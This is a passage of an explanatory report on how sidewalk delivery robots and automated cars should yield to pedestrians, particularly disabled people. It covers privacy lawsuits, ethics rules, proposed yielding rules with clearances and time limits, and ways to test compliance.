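2. If a robot saves its most careful behavior for people it has identified, it will be too careless with those it has missed.
3. Behavior that works for someone who cannot step aside also works for someone who can.
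4. Robots can afford to behave this way with everyone.

Both sides can agree that people's needs differ, so their main disagreement is over how much delay slowing down for everyone would cause. For a sidewalk robot, the delay is small. Slowing from 4 mph to 2 mph over the six meters around each pedestrian adds a little over three seconds, so 30 encounters would make a delivery less than two minutes late.

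A driverless car would lose more time by always driving slowly. Driving at 12.5 mph instead of 17 mph would add about four minutes to a three-mile trip, and most roads allow higher speeds than these. So the car needs some way to decide when to be especially careful, but it can often use the place and time, such as school drop-off, when the Santa Monica crash happened.

Serve took this approach after one of its robots drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. Its chief executive said three sensors had failed at once, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). The company then made its robots slow down near bus shelters, which protects people behind the glass even if the robot detects neither them nor the glass. Moura similarly recommends collecting data on places, such as the locations of curb cuts, as well as on people.

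The two positions are compatible if software uses labels only to add caution. A robot could start by giving everyone enough room and time for a person who cannot adapt, then wait longer when it recognizes a wheelchair. If it fails to recognize the wheelchair, the user still gets the default room and time, and if it mistakes a stroller for a wheelchair, it waits a few seconds longer than necessary. Using labels to reduce caution is dangerous, as when a robot passes closer or faster because someone looks young and agile.

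### Testing the two positions

A woman with a heart condition or severe arthritis may have no visible sign of it, so a robot that looks for vulnerable people will treat her as a fit adult. If the robot instead gives everyone the time a vulnerable person might need, she gets enough time without having to disclose anything. This case counts heavily against relying on identification, because better cameras would not solve the problem.

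Even when someone's aid is visible, a robot cannot tell from it what they need. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyzes 8,883 judgments of sidewalk barriers by 135 people who use mobility aids, and finds large differences between people with the same aid. A missing curb ramp might block one wheelchair user completely and mean only a short detour for another. The study's software can learn a person's needs from a few answers, which would be useful in a route-planning app, but a passing robot cannot question everyone it meets. People could carry a device that broadcasts their needs, but robots should treat them safely without one. Moura asks for protection for people who choose to share less of their data.

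A deaf adult also looks like anyone else. If a robot beeps from behind and the person does not move aside, the software might predict that they heard it and decided to hold their course. It would be safer to assume they are unaware of the robot, and to wait or pass with plenty of room. The same response suits someone wearing headphones, so the robot does not have to identify why the person failed to react.

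A child on a kick scooter is a better case for recognizing age. The child may be moving at 3 meters per second, faster than most pedestrians, and may turn without warning. A robot that measures only speed would allow for how fast the child is moving but not for a sudden turn. A label such as "child" would help, but "cyclist" could make matters worse by leading the robot to expect a steady path.

Measuring height would give a robot most of the benefit of recognising age or disability. The robot could leave extra room for anyone whose head is less than about 1.4 metres above the ground, which would include most young children, most seated wheelchair users, some short adults and anyone bending down to tie a shoe. All of them are more easily hidden by obstacles, and extra room harms none of them. Lidar can measure height without estimating anyone's age, but a tall 12-year-old would get only the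 default amount of room.

Treating everyone as vulnerable is hardest in a crowd. Outside a train station at rush hour, someone is always within a meter of the robot, so it cannot keep a generous shy distance, the minimum gap an authority sets. If it stops for everyone, it may not move at all, and a wheelchair user behind it will be stuck.

A robot that recognised disability could get through a crowd by squeezing past agile commuters and waiting only for people with canes or wheelchairs. But giving people less room because they haven't been identified as disabled is dangerous, and crowds are where people most often hide one another from the sensors. The robot would pass close to a blind commuter whose cane was behind somebody's suitcase.

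It would be better for the company not to send the robot there at rush hour. If a crowd forms unexpectedly, the robot can creep toward the nearest wall or wide space instead of stopping in the middle. It will sometimes have to come closer to people than it otherwise would, but at very low speed. The delay then falls on the delivery company and its customer. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would force them to compete for sidewalk space. A company forces them into that competition when it sends a robot onto a packed sidewalk and relies on the software to handle the crowd.

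Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, used the term "edge cases" for situations that robot developers have not yet modeled. The term fits a newly cleaned glass panel, but Moura objects to using it for disabled people because it treats their safety as something to add later. Robotics practitioners told Han and colleagues in interviews that companies often address accessibility only after problems arise. A default yielding behavior that suits people who cannot adapt to the robot avoids this delay, because the company has to build it before the first delivery.

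### What it costs in privacy

On October 9, 2026, a Coco customer and a Serve customer filed two proposed class actions in Illinois against the companies, Oberoi reported in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* in the Chicago Sun-Times. The customers allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they collected their food. They also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of passersby on the sidewalk.

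The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. The plaintiffs suing Coco and Serve want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its systems are not designed to identify individuals or create biometric profiles.

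If the allegations about passersby are true, a better consent form cannot solve the companies' problem, because a robot cannot get a written signature from everyone on the sidewalk the way an app can get a customer's agreement to a scan. Software that estimated people's ages from their facial geometry would have the same problem.

Detecting a wheelchair or measuring someone's height is probably safer legally, because neither requires a scan that could identify the person. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) discusses *Zellmer v. Meta*, in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim under the Illinois law because Meta could not have used the face scan to identify the plaintiff. That reasoning would help a company whose robots classify people without identifying them. But the Chicago cases were filed in a state court, which does not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois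 law.

A label can expose someone even if it contains no name or face. Suppose 500 people pass a corner each morning and five of them use wheelchairs. If a log records "wheelchair user, heading north, 8:10 a.m." on several days, the entries may all describe the same woman, and would then show when she is away from home. The EU expert report on driverless vehicles covers this kind of risk, and according to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), its recommendations include protecting individuals at group level as well as safeguarding informational privacy.

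Stored video is a bigger threat to privacy than a temporary label. The complaints allege that Coco shares data with OpenAI to train AI and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies. Anyone who obtains raw video could later search it for faces, wheelchairs or children, whether or not the robot labeled them. Treating everyone alike does not protect their privacy if the company keeps the footage. A robot that detects a wheelchair, waits an extra five seconds and then deletes the label and the images reveals much less than one that stores its video.

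Some sensors collect less personal information than others. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a hospital dataset of more than 17,000 images that used depth measurements partly to protect privacy. Depth images show a person's outline and distance but far less of the face. They may be enough to detect a wheelchair or measure height, but reading a traffic signal requires a color camera.

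Privacy also limits what researchers can learn. Ahmed and colleagues blurred faces and excluded 116 images of children, so their results do not show how well the models work for a child in a wheelchair. The students in the Montreal parking lot consented to the filming but did not use mobility aids. Moura wants better data on disabled people but warns that they already face excessive surveillance and that the data could expose them to discrimination. Companies could pay disabled volunteers to take part in tests and keep those recordings separate from street footage. They would then need labels for testing, but the robots on the street would not.

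### Does the German ban apply to everyday courtesy?

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert group appointed by Germany's transport minister, published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The rules prohibit any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. If a car can only choose between hitting a child and hitting an older person, its software must not choose by age. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, gave the same answer when Just Auto asked him about that example.

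The commission reasoned partly that protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian calculations. It therefore also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, though it said general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A rule that favored children might save more years of life in total, but it would mean choosing in advance to hit older people instead.

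The commission also doubted that anyone could program such choices well. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterward. The commission argued that a programmer cannot readily turn such hindsight judgments about particular emergencies into a general rule in advance.

Neither argument applies when a robot waits longer for someone with a walker. Nobody has to lose for that person to benefit, and a robot that waits unnecessarily can then move on. The ban covers only unavoidable accidents. Under another of the commission's rules, vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which allows extra care and may sometimes require it.

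The distinction is less clear when giving one person more room leaves someone else with less. Suppose a car moves half a meter to the left to give a child more space, and this brings it closer to a cyclist. A crash can still be avoided, so the German ban does not apply, but the car has shifted some risk from the child to the cyclist. Slowing down would usually be fairer because it makes both safer.

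*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, suggests comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If wheelchair users accounted for 1% of time on the road but 3% of deaths, their share of the harm would be three times their share of the exposure. Regulators could then require cars to behave differently around them, so that cars adapt to vulnerable people instead of the other way around. The report names young children, wheelchair users and visually impaired people as possible examples of such groups.

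They attach three conditions. The car must be able to detect and respond to the group reliably, evidence must show that the group suffers disproportionate harm, and the change must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. Based on the Montreal results, a car might meet the first condition for wheelchair users in good visibility, but not for cane users. For sidewalk robots, nobody could currently check the second condition, because the available incident counts do not show how often robots meet disabled people. Requiring such proof makes sense when a car shifts risk onto others, but it seems excessive for a robot that only waits a few extra seconds.

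The German and EU reports differ most over emergencies. The EU experts say that regulators may let a car's behavior in an unavoidable crash follow from the principles that distribute risk in ordinary driving, as long as that behavior does not conflict with basic ethical and legal principles. A car that normally keeps farther from wheelchair users might therefore tend to hit someone else in such a crash. The car would break the German rule if its software made that choice because one person was in a wheelchair.

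A manufacturer could largely avoid the conflict by using labels to decide how early the car slows down and how long it waits, but withholding them from the software that takes over once a crash is unavoidable. Labels could still affect who is hit, because a car that has already moved away from one person may be able to hit only the other.

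## What should a robot do when it meets someone on a narrow path?

A robot that treats everyone as unable to step aside still has to start moving early enough, go to the right place and leave enough room. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, an article for city officials, write that there is "no existing answer" to how robots should yield to pedestrians. At present, pedestrians often yield to the robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, researchers spent a week walking alongside delivery robots in each of two Seoul districts. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved aside first and instead sounded a car horn or played a voice asking to pass. In the busier district, commuters looked straight ahead, over the knee-high robots, so they often dodged at the last moment.

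This arrangement fails anyone who cannot hear the horn, see the robot or leave the path.

### What disabled people ask for

Han and colleagues asked 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, how they would want a sidewalk robot to behave. In video interviews, the researchers showed them footage of a delivery robot and asked about different sizes, speeds, distances and ways of passing. The researchers then interviewed eight roboticists, half from industry and half from universities, and held four workshops that each paired a disabled person with a roboticist.

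Ten of the 15 worried that they would be the ones who had to move, for example by backing up, changing route or driving onto the grass. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Three saw a problem with robots that stop to let people pass, because they may stop where the wheelchair is heading. Someone in a manual wheelchair then has to spend time and effort steering around the robot.

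Fourteen participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk. There were gaps between the robots, but two people said they would hesitate to go through the gaps because they could not tell whether there was enough room or whether the robots were about to move. A robot may therefore have to leave more room than a wheelchair needs and then stay still.

Participants also wanted a way to order a robot off the sidewalk, by voice or with a button. The roboticists suggested rules for the robots, such as keeping to one side, staying a minimum distance from people and replanning their route when someone approaches a curb ramp. One wanted to limit how many robots could be on a street at once.

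The interviews show what people expect and want, which may differ from what they would do on a real sidewalk. The oldest participant was 52, so the interviews reveal little about older pedestrians. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* found that mobile robots caused visually impaired bystanders fear and anxiety because the robots gave them no feedback they could perceive. Neither study set out to recruit deaf people, whose preferences may also differ.

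### Moving aside early

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested what people prefer when a robot comes toward them. In the study, 42 employees of a Toyota subsidiary walked down a mock apartment hallway toward a delivery robot 65 cm wide. In one version, the robot moved from the middle of the hallway to the side when the person was 8 meters away. In the others, it stopped at 1.2 meters, slowed at 1.2 meters, or kept its speed and relied on short-range collision avoidance.

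Participants rated moving aside early as safer and smoother than the three alternatives. They did not rate it significantly more polite than stopping, but one participant disliked the stopping robot because "it also kind of stops me." The robot that moved early also ended up 20 cm closer to the wall, so people may have liked the extra room as well as the early warning.

Reacting at eight meters suited a robot traveling at only 0.4 m/s. If the person walks at 1.2 m/s, they approach each other at 1.6 m/s and would meet in five seconds. A sidewalk robot going 1.4 m/s (about 3 mph) would have to react at 13 meters to give the same five seconds. In a pilot with ten people, some found a 10-meter reaction confusing, so if a robot moves aside much earlier, people may not understand why.

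At a blind corner, no behavior was clearly better than the others. The robot could not detect the person early, so long-range sensing no longer helped. A sidewalk robot should therefore slow down before such a corner, even if its sensors detect nobody.

In the comparison versions, Shiba and colleagues planned the robot's path to allow 0.7 meters of walking space, based on the width across a large man's forearms. A wheelchair user needs more space, and the researchers leave tests with children, older people and disabled people to future studies.

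### How close is too close?

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 adults aged 23 to 41 walk toward a robot in a hallway 3.2 meters wide. An operator secretly steered the robot past them. Comfort rose steeply as the closest distance between robot and person increased to about 0.5 meters, then leveled off at greater distances. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 4.04 when the robot traveled at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at twice that speed.

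The volunteers were young, and 20 of them were already familiar with mobile robots, so half a meter might not reassure everyone. Robots should treat it as a minimum and leave more space when they move faster.

ISO (2024) calls a minimum of this kind the shy distance, which is the base measure, set by an authority, that a robot must attempt to maintain from bystanders. It does not specify a number, but it gives example multiples. A robot might need only 0.5 shy distances when passing another robot, but 3.0 when following a person. If a city set the base at 0.5 meters, these would be 0.25 and 1.5 meters. If the city changed the base outside a school or nursing home, every other distance there would change in proportion.

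The definition only requires a robot to *attempt* to keep the distance, so a robot that tried and failed would comply even if it then blocked someone's path for ten minutes.

ISO intended to cover such behavior in Part 7 of its 4448 series, on how robots should act on human pathways, and received the proposal for that part on May 2, 2024. The Urban Robotics Foundation, which helps develop the series, aimed to complete it in 2025, according to Innovation Factory. In July 2026, Moe and Andrews still described the rules on stepping aside and shy distance as drafts. They note that ISO standards have no direct legal force in the United States, although cities could cite them in permits.

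### A rule in five parts

Companies already promise to yield. Serve Robotics says that when space is tight, its robots are designed to slow down, yield or find another safe route. Nobody could check this promise from a video, because it does not define "tight" or limit how long a person may have to wait. A checkable rule needs at least five parts:

| Part | What it requires | Illustrative value |
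|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot reacts when it predicts that someone will need the space it occupies or is about to enter | At least 5 seconds before they would meet |
| Clearance | The person gets a free width, plus a shy distance if the robot is moving | 0.91 m, plus 0.5 m |
| Action | The robot goes to the nearest place that gives this clearance, and stays there until the person has passed | The edge of a wide path, or a passing space |
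| Time limit | Nobody has to wait longer than this for the robot | 5 seconds on a sidewalk; no wait for someone in the road |
| Fallback | If the robot cannot meet the limit, it alerts a teleoperator and keeps making room | Creep toward the nearest wide place |

The 0.91 meters (36 inches) is the width an accessible route needs, and the half meter comes from the comfort trials. The five-second trigger follows from the hallway study, but the time limit is a judgment, and a city could reasonably choose three seconds or eight. Without a limit, a robot could wait indefinitely and still count as yielding.

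The trigger applies to anyone, with or without a disability, including people who are still approaching. If a robot waits to react until a wheelchair user is at the foot of a ramp, it no longer has enough time to get out of the way.

### Meeting head-on

A robot 0.6 meters wide and a wheelchair user cannot pass each other on a minimum-width path of 1.22 meters (48 inches), because only 0.62 meters is left beside the robot.

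Even on a six-foot (1.83-meter) path, a moving robot and its shy distance take up 1.1 meters, leaving only 0.73 meters for a wheelchair user. The robot therefore has to pull over and stop before the wheelchair user arrives, so that they have 1.23 meters and can choose how far from the robot to pass.

| Path width | Left beside a robot stopped at the edge | Left beside a moving robot, after 0.5 m shy distance | What the robot can do |
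|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 m (4 ft) | 0.62 m | 0.12 m | Stay out while anyone is coming |
| 1.52 m (5 ft) | 0.92 m | 0.42 m | Stop at the edge |
| 1.83 m (6 ft) | 1.23 m | 0.73 m | Stop at the edge |
| 2.13 m (7 ft) | 1.53 m | 1.03 m | Keep moving along the edge |

These figures assume a clear, straight path. A tree or trash can takes up width just as a second robot would. Even on the six-foot path, a wheelchair user traveling down the middle would have to shift 14 cm to keep the full 0.91 meters clear of the stopped robot. This small adjustment becomes unpleasant if the robot doesn't stop early.

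If the path is too narrow for the robot to pull over, the robot has to use a passing space. The nearest one behind it may be almost 61 meters (200 feet) back, which would take 44 seconds to reach at 1.4 m/s.

At that speed, the robot would stay ahead of a person walking toward it at 1.2 m/s, so the person would not have to stop. But a robot probably should not reverse at full speed, because someone may have entered the path behind it. At half speed, the trip takes 87 seconds.

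How long the other person has to wait depends on how early the robot reacts. Suppose the robot is a distance *x* past the last passing space when it detects someone a distance *d* ahead. It reverses at speed *r*, while the person keeps approaching at speed *p*. The robot reaches the space after *x*/*r* seconds, and the person would reach it after (*d* + *x*)/*p* seconds. The person therefore loses

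*x*/*r* − (*d* + *x*)/*p*

seconds, or none if the result is negative. If the robot detects the person 20 meters ahead and reverses 61 meters at 0.7 m/s, someone walking at 1.2 m/s loses about 20 seconds. A person in a power wheelchair going 1.8 m/s loses 42 seconds. Slower people lose less, so a company that tested only with slow walkers would miss the problem.

To keep the walker's delay within five seconds, the robot must not go more than about 36 meters past the last passing space. It could go farther if it detected people earlier or could safely reverse faster.

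A robot should wait at a wide spot if someone is coming the other way and the stretch ahead is too narrow for it to pull over. It should also wait if it cannot detect whether the whole stretch is empty, unless it can back out within the time limit. While it waits, it has to leave enough room for two wheelchair users to pass each other there.

Someone may enter a narrow stretch from the far end after the robot has started along it. If people enter at random times, one a minute on average, the chance that nobody enters during the robot's 44-second trip is *e*^(−44/60), or 48%. With one person every ten minutes, it is 93%. On the busier path, the robot would meet someone on about half its trips, so it should take another route. It also needs another route if people often follow it in, because anyone behind it blocks its retreat.

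Many planners are poorly suited to deciding whether a robot should enter a narrow path. Probst, Wenzel and colleagues explain in *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) that leading planners resolve the next encounter well but do not focus on planning further ahead. Their method adds a separate planner that looks for gaps in the crowd and steers the robot toward them, which usually makes the path slightly longer. A robot at a narrow sidewalk similarly needs one part of its software to decide whether to enter and another to handle whoever it meets.

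Part 3 of ISO's 4448 series also covers this middle distance, including how a robot anticipates risks partway along its route. ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working group draft and registered it on May 4, 2026.

Robots also have to avoid blocking one another. Two robots that are each 0.6 meters wide, with a quarter of a meter between them, need 1.45 meters, so they cannot pass on a 1.22-meter path. In Viodi's *Get Ready for Sidewalk Robots* (2021), Bern Grush, who leads the ISO 4448 project, suggested that robots generally travel only clockwise around a block. The city could make exceptions where this caused a long detour. This would prevent head-on meetings between robots, but it would not help a wheelchair user coming the other way.

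### Overtaking

A robot that catches up with a slower person can pass only where the path is at least 2.01 meters wide, which allows for the robot, the shy distance and the person's own 0.91 meters. The path must stay this wide until the robot has finished passing. For example, suppose a robot 0.7 meters long travels at 1.4 m/s and catches up with a person in a wheelchair 1.2 meters long, who travels at 0.6 m/s. The robot starts to pass from 1.5 meters behind and moves back across only once it is 1.5 meters ahead. It gains 0.8 meters every second, so it needs about six seconds and 8.6 meters of wide path.

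Elsewhere, the robot has to stay behind. ISO's example of 3.0 shy distances suits this case, because a machine half a meter behind someone is alarming even if it never touches them. Following the wheelchair for the full 61 meters would delay the robot by about 58 seconds. After following someone for half a minute, the robot should drop back farther, since the person may feel chased and speed up.

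A robot that cuts in too soon after overtaking someone would repeat Mark Chaney's accident in West Hollywood, where a robot stopped just ahead of his scooter. A robot must be able to keep going after it overtakes, so it should not start to overtake if a ramp, doorway or group of people just ahead might make it stop.

### Curb ramps and crosswalks

A curb ramp that rises 15 cm at a 1:12 slope is 1.8 meters long. To clear the ramp and a 1.22-meter landing, a robot 0.7 meters long has to travel about 3.7 meters, which takes 2.7 seconds at 1.4 m/s. The robot should start only if nobody is likely to reach either end within five seconds. Otherwise, it should wait on the sidewalk, clear of both the ramp and the landing.

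The case is harder when a robot is already in the crosswalk as a wheelchair user reaches the top of the ramp. A crosswalk is usually wider than the ramp, so the robot can keep to one side and let the person come down. If the signal is about to change, the robot should go up first. The person then waits safely at the top for about three seconds, whereas a robot left at the foot of the ramp could trap both them and anyone crossing behind it.

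Before it enters a crosswalk, the robot should check that it has time to finish and that the far ramp is likely to be free. It should also let everyone else at the curb go first, so that if it stalls on the far ramp, they are already across. The robot may have to wait for another signal cycle, which delays its customer by a minute or two.

The five-second allowance does not apply in the road, because nobody there should have to wait for the robot. If the robot has a problem halfway across, it should go to whichever side has a free ramp instead of stopping to ask a teleoperator for help.

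### Why robots freeze in crowds

Many planning programs rule out every speed and direction that could lead to a collision with someone nearby, then pick the best of what is left. Most options remain when there is only one pedestrian, but in a dense crowd each person can eliminate different options until none are left, and the robot stands still. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) calls this the freezing robot problem and treats more than one person per square meter as dense.

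A hospital corridor can reach two people per square meter at a shift change. A robot 0.6 meters wide and 0.7 meters long that keeps half a meter clear on every side needs about 2.5 square meters, the space five people would take up at that density.

Standing still can be the wrong response when the robot is on a ramp, in a doorway or in the only gap wide enough for a wheelchair, because it blocks people who need to pass. Scoring a planner only on collisions makes stopping look safe, since the score leaves out the people the robot blocks. A stopped robot also makes the crowd around it denser, which leaves it even fewer ways out.

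Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, compared freezing with other responses in a video game about a hotel fire. Fifty-six young adults escaped along a corridor 2.2 meters wide that contained four robots. They ranked four behaviors from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the side, or into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
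| Moved along the wall toward the exit | 2.25 |
| Froze | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path, down the middle | 3.55 |

The players were calmer when the robots could pull into niches. When the corridor had niches but the robots moved along the wall, players felt more delayed, even though nothing blocked their way. People apparently expect a robot to use a niche if people can see one.

A game cannot show how a frightened crowd would move, and no player had to get a wheelchair past the robots. But the preference for moving aside over stopping matches the finding of the hallway study, which used a real robot and did not involve an emergency.

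Machine learning can reduce freezing, but at the risk of collisions. Zhang and colleagues trained a planner in simulated crowds and tested it in denser ones. It reached its destination in more than 99% of runs and froze much less than conventional planners. However, about 14% of runs in randomly moving crowds included a collision. A person with a white cane would be safer if the robot stayed out of the crowd.

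A robot can usually anticipate a crowd at a bus stop. When it detects an approaching bus or a group of people waiting, it should wait before it reaches the stop rather than continue until it is blocked. It should stay out of the path between the shelter and the bus doors. If the bus lowers a ramp, a wheelchair user needs room to roll off and turn. The bus will normally leave within a minute or so. If the stop stays crowded, the robot can cross the street or take another block.

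### When the robot breaks down

A robot with a dead motor cannot get out of the way, so the company has to plan for that before it sends the robot out. Many faults give some warning. A robot with a failing sensor or a low battery can move to the edge of a wide stretch instead of stopping immediately where it is. If it cannot move at all, it cannot meet the five-second limit and should alert a teleoperator immediately.

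Participants in Han and colleagues' interviews wanted a way to contact the operator directly. In case the operator didn't answer, they suggested that the robot give bystanders clear instructions for disabling it and moving it safely. One workshop pair designed a robot that other sidewalk users could move out of the way, with limited access to its controls.

These features are worth having, but they depend on someone who is willing and able to help. A person with limited hand strength may be unable to push an 83-pound Starship robot, let alone a 220-pound Serve robot. It is also difficult for a robot to get people's attention. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot fitted with a moving flagpole that waved and pointed to ask for help. The flagpole did not significantly increase the number of people who engaged with the robot, so the researchers then tested a two-note beep.

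Even willing helpers would be doing the company's work for free. The fallback should therefore be an employee who can reach the robot quickly. A company that cannot get an employee to a narrow street within a few minutes should not route robots along it.

### Lights and sounds

In a study by Han and colleagues, nine of the 15 participants wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. The researchers warn that their suggestions about voice may not suit people with visual impairments. A blind pedestrian may be listening for traffic, which a talking robot could drown out.

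A simple beep may not be enough to clear the way in a crowd. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) studied blind people using a guide robot built like a suitcase. One participant thought an alert would work if only one or two people were nearby, but that people in a busy place might mistake it for a phone and ignore it. The participant suggested an announcement that an "AI suitcase" was passing through.

A delivery robot should not clear people out of its way, but it must make recognizable sounds that tell a blind pedestrian where it is and whether it is moving. A soft, steady sound from the robot itself would let a listener locate it, and a different sound could mean that it has stopped. If it went silent when it stopped, a blind person could not tell whether it had left or was standing in front of them.

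For deaf people, lights can replace some of this when the robot is in front of them. Text is less useful, because robots are low and people have little time to read as they pass. Icons can confuse people. One of Han and colleagues' participants wondered who is supposed to move when a robot displays a left arrow.

No international standard settles these choices. ISO abandoned a proposal on social communication by sidewalk devices in April 2024, although the overview it published that August still lists a part on communication signals. Without a standard, each company can choose its own sounds, and blind pedestrians have to learn each company's set.

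The robot's movement may be its most widely understood signal. If it moves to the edge five seconds before it meets someone who can see it, that person can tell that it has detected them and where it will pass. The robot should never wait for a person to respond to a sound or light before it makes room.

### Should some robots go first?

A September 2025 workshop concluded that robots should adapt to bystanders, because bystanders have not agreed to deal with robots and have no training. MassRobotics held the workshop with ASTM International, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Urban Robotics Foundation. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) announced the four organizations' full report in April 2026.

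In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, Bern Grush argues that a rule that robots must always give priority to humans is inadequate. He gives four kinds of exception: automated wheelchairs, robotic guide dogs, robots carrying emergency medical supplies and police robots. Grush is executive director of the Urban Robotics Foundation and head of the ISO project, according to his World Economic Forum biography.

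The automated wheelchair is his most convincing case. ISO counts it as a public-area mobile robot even when it carries a passenger. A rule that made every such robot give way would therefore give a disabled passenger the lowest priority, while someone in a manual wheelchair kept their usual priority. The passenger may not control the steering and so may be unable to object.

This problem is solved if the duty to yield applies only to machines traveling without a person. A passenger in an automated wheelchair then has the same priority as anyone else in a wheelchair, and so does a blind person following a robotic guide dog. An empty automated wheelchair returning to its station should yield like a delivery robot. This rule still fits the workshop's principle, which was meant to protect people from machines, because the machines it exempts are part of how a person gets around.

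Yielding to pedestrians could delay a robot carrying emergency medical supplies long enough for a patient to die. But a sidewalk robot is a poor choice for such a delivery. At 1.4 m/s, it takes about six minutes to travel 500 meters. A person jogging at 3 m/s takes less than three, and can ask people to move and explain why. Giving a robot priority matters more inside a hospital, where it may already have the medicine and staff can learn what its signal means.

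Grush also asks whether a medical robot should pass very close to a pedestrian if a detour would delay it critically. It should not, because the pedestrian may be deaf, blind or unable to move, and so unable to respond to the robot's signal. A robot with priority could reasonably ask people to wait, but it should still give them the same clearance and stay out of any path where it might trap someone. A police robot could follow the same rule, and officers at the scene could clear the way for it.

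Any exception gives operators an incentive to cheat. Grush points out that a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate their priority, and asks how an authority could verify that a robot really carries medical supplies. One answer is to have a hospital or dispatcher authorize each emergency trip, instead of letting the operator label its own robots. The authority could then compare the robot's log with the hospital's records. If most of a company's robots claimed to be on emergency trips at lunchtime, that would be strong evidence of cheating.

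## How can yielding be tested?

A rule that contains distances and times gives testers something to measure. An overhead camera and the robot's own log can supply most of the data. Five measurements show whether the robot made room or left the person to adapt:

| Measurement | How to take it | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance | Shortest gap between the robot and any part of the person, including a footrest or cane tip, plus the free width beside the robot | 0.5 m from a moving robot; 0.91 m of free width |
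| Delay | Person's time over a marked stretch, minus their usual time with no robot there | 5 seconds; none in the road |
| Forced change of path | Whether the person had to reverse, leave the pavement or enter the road | Never |
| Time to free a ramp | From when someone is 5 seconds away until the ramp and its landing are both empty | 5 seconds |
| Teleoperator help | Share of encounters in which an operator stepped in, and how long that took | Set by the city, for a stated number of robots per operator |

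The pass marks follow the rule for narrow paths.

Delay is the hardest to measure, because the same person's travel time varies from run to run. If a wheelchair user's time over a 20-meter stretch has a standard deviation of one second, the difference between one run with a robot and one without has a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds. Averaging ten runs of each kind cuts this to about 0.45 seconds, which is precise enough to check a five-second limit.

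An encounter should pass only if it meets every limit. A robot that stops three meters from everyone will score well on clearance and badly on delay, while one that squeezes past will do the opposite. Averages can also hide long delays. If 99 people lose no time and one is stuck for 200 seconds, the average delay is only two seconds.

### What collision counts leave out

A collision count would miss a robot that blocked a curb ramp all day without hitting anybody. ROBOTIS's *Avoiding obstacles and slowing down with AI eyes*, a news story on the South Korean robot maker's site, reports that the company's GAEMI robot made more than 2,400 deliveries without an accident. A police official quoted in the story took the absence of accidents in South Korea's sidewalk trials as a sign of a minimum level of safety.

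That is reasonable evidence against frequent collisions, but the record would look the same if GAEMI had blocked somebody on every trip. Even 2,400 deliveries without an accident cannot rule out an accident rate of one in 800, as explained below.

### Simulated pedestrians

In a simulation, a company can run a virtual robot past thousands of modeled pedestrians overnight. It can vary the path width, walking speed and starting positions, and try situations too dangerous to stage with people.

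Simulation results depend on how the modeled pedestrians behave. If they avoid obstacles as most real people do, a modeled wheelchair user may swerve onto the grass, and the simulation will record a successful encounter. Testers should therefore run each scenario both with a pedestrian who adapts and with one who keeps the same course and speed. If a robot has two collisions in 1,000 runs with the first and 300 in 1,000 runs with the second, the pedestrian was preventing nearly all of the collisions by adapting. In a crowd, only one pedestrian at a time should keep a fixed course and speed, or the modeled people will walk into one another.

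Simulation gives weaker evidence about how well sensors detect people. Unless it reproduces how lidar reflects off a thin cane or how low sun affects a camera, it shows only what the robot would do after detecting someone.

### A child dummy behind parked cars

Track tests use real sensors and brakes. Euro NCAP, a program that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a test that simulates a child coming out from behind parked vehicles. The current version is in the program's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

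The car drives straight ahead at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), in steps of 10 km/h. Two dark vehicles are parked along the near side of the road, a small family car next to the child's path and a small SUV behind it. A child dummy moves out from behind them at 5 km/h. The dummy is articulated, unlike the plain cylinders in warehouse tests. The laboratory times its movement so that a car that did not brake would hit it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across the car's front. The six speeds and three impact points make 18 combinations by day and 18 at night.

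A car gets full marks for a combination if it avoids the dummy and may get partial marks if it brakes enough before impact. A car tested at 60 km/h still earns three-quarters of the marks in the main part of the test if it hits the dummy at 10 km/h or less. Partial marks make sense for emergency braking, because a slow impact is much less dangerous than a fast one, but a test of yielding should not give marks to a car that hits a child.

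The laboratory runs only some of the combinations. The manufacturer either simulates the results or simply claims them, and Euro NCAP picks some at random to check. It checks three from the main range and two from an extended range by day, and the same numbers at night. If a manufacturer had exaggerated a third of its main-range results, the three daytime checks in that range would miss all the exaggerated results about 30% of the time, and the six main-range checks across day and night would miss them all about 9% of the time.

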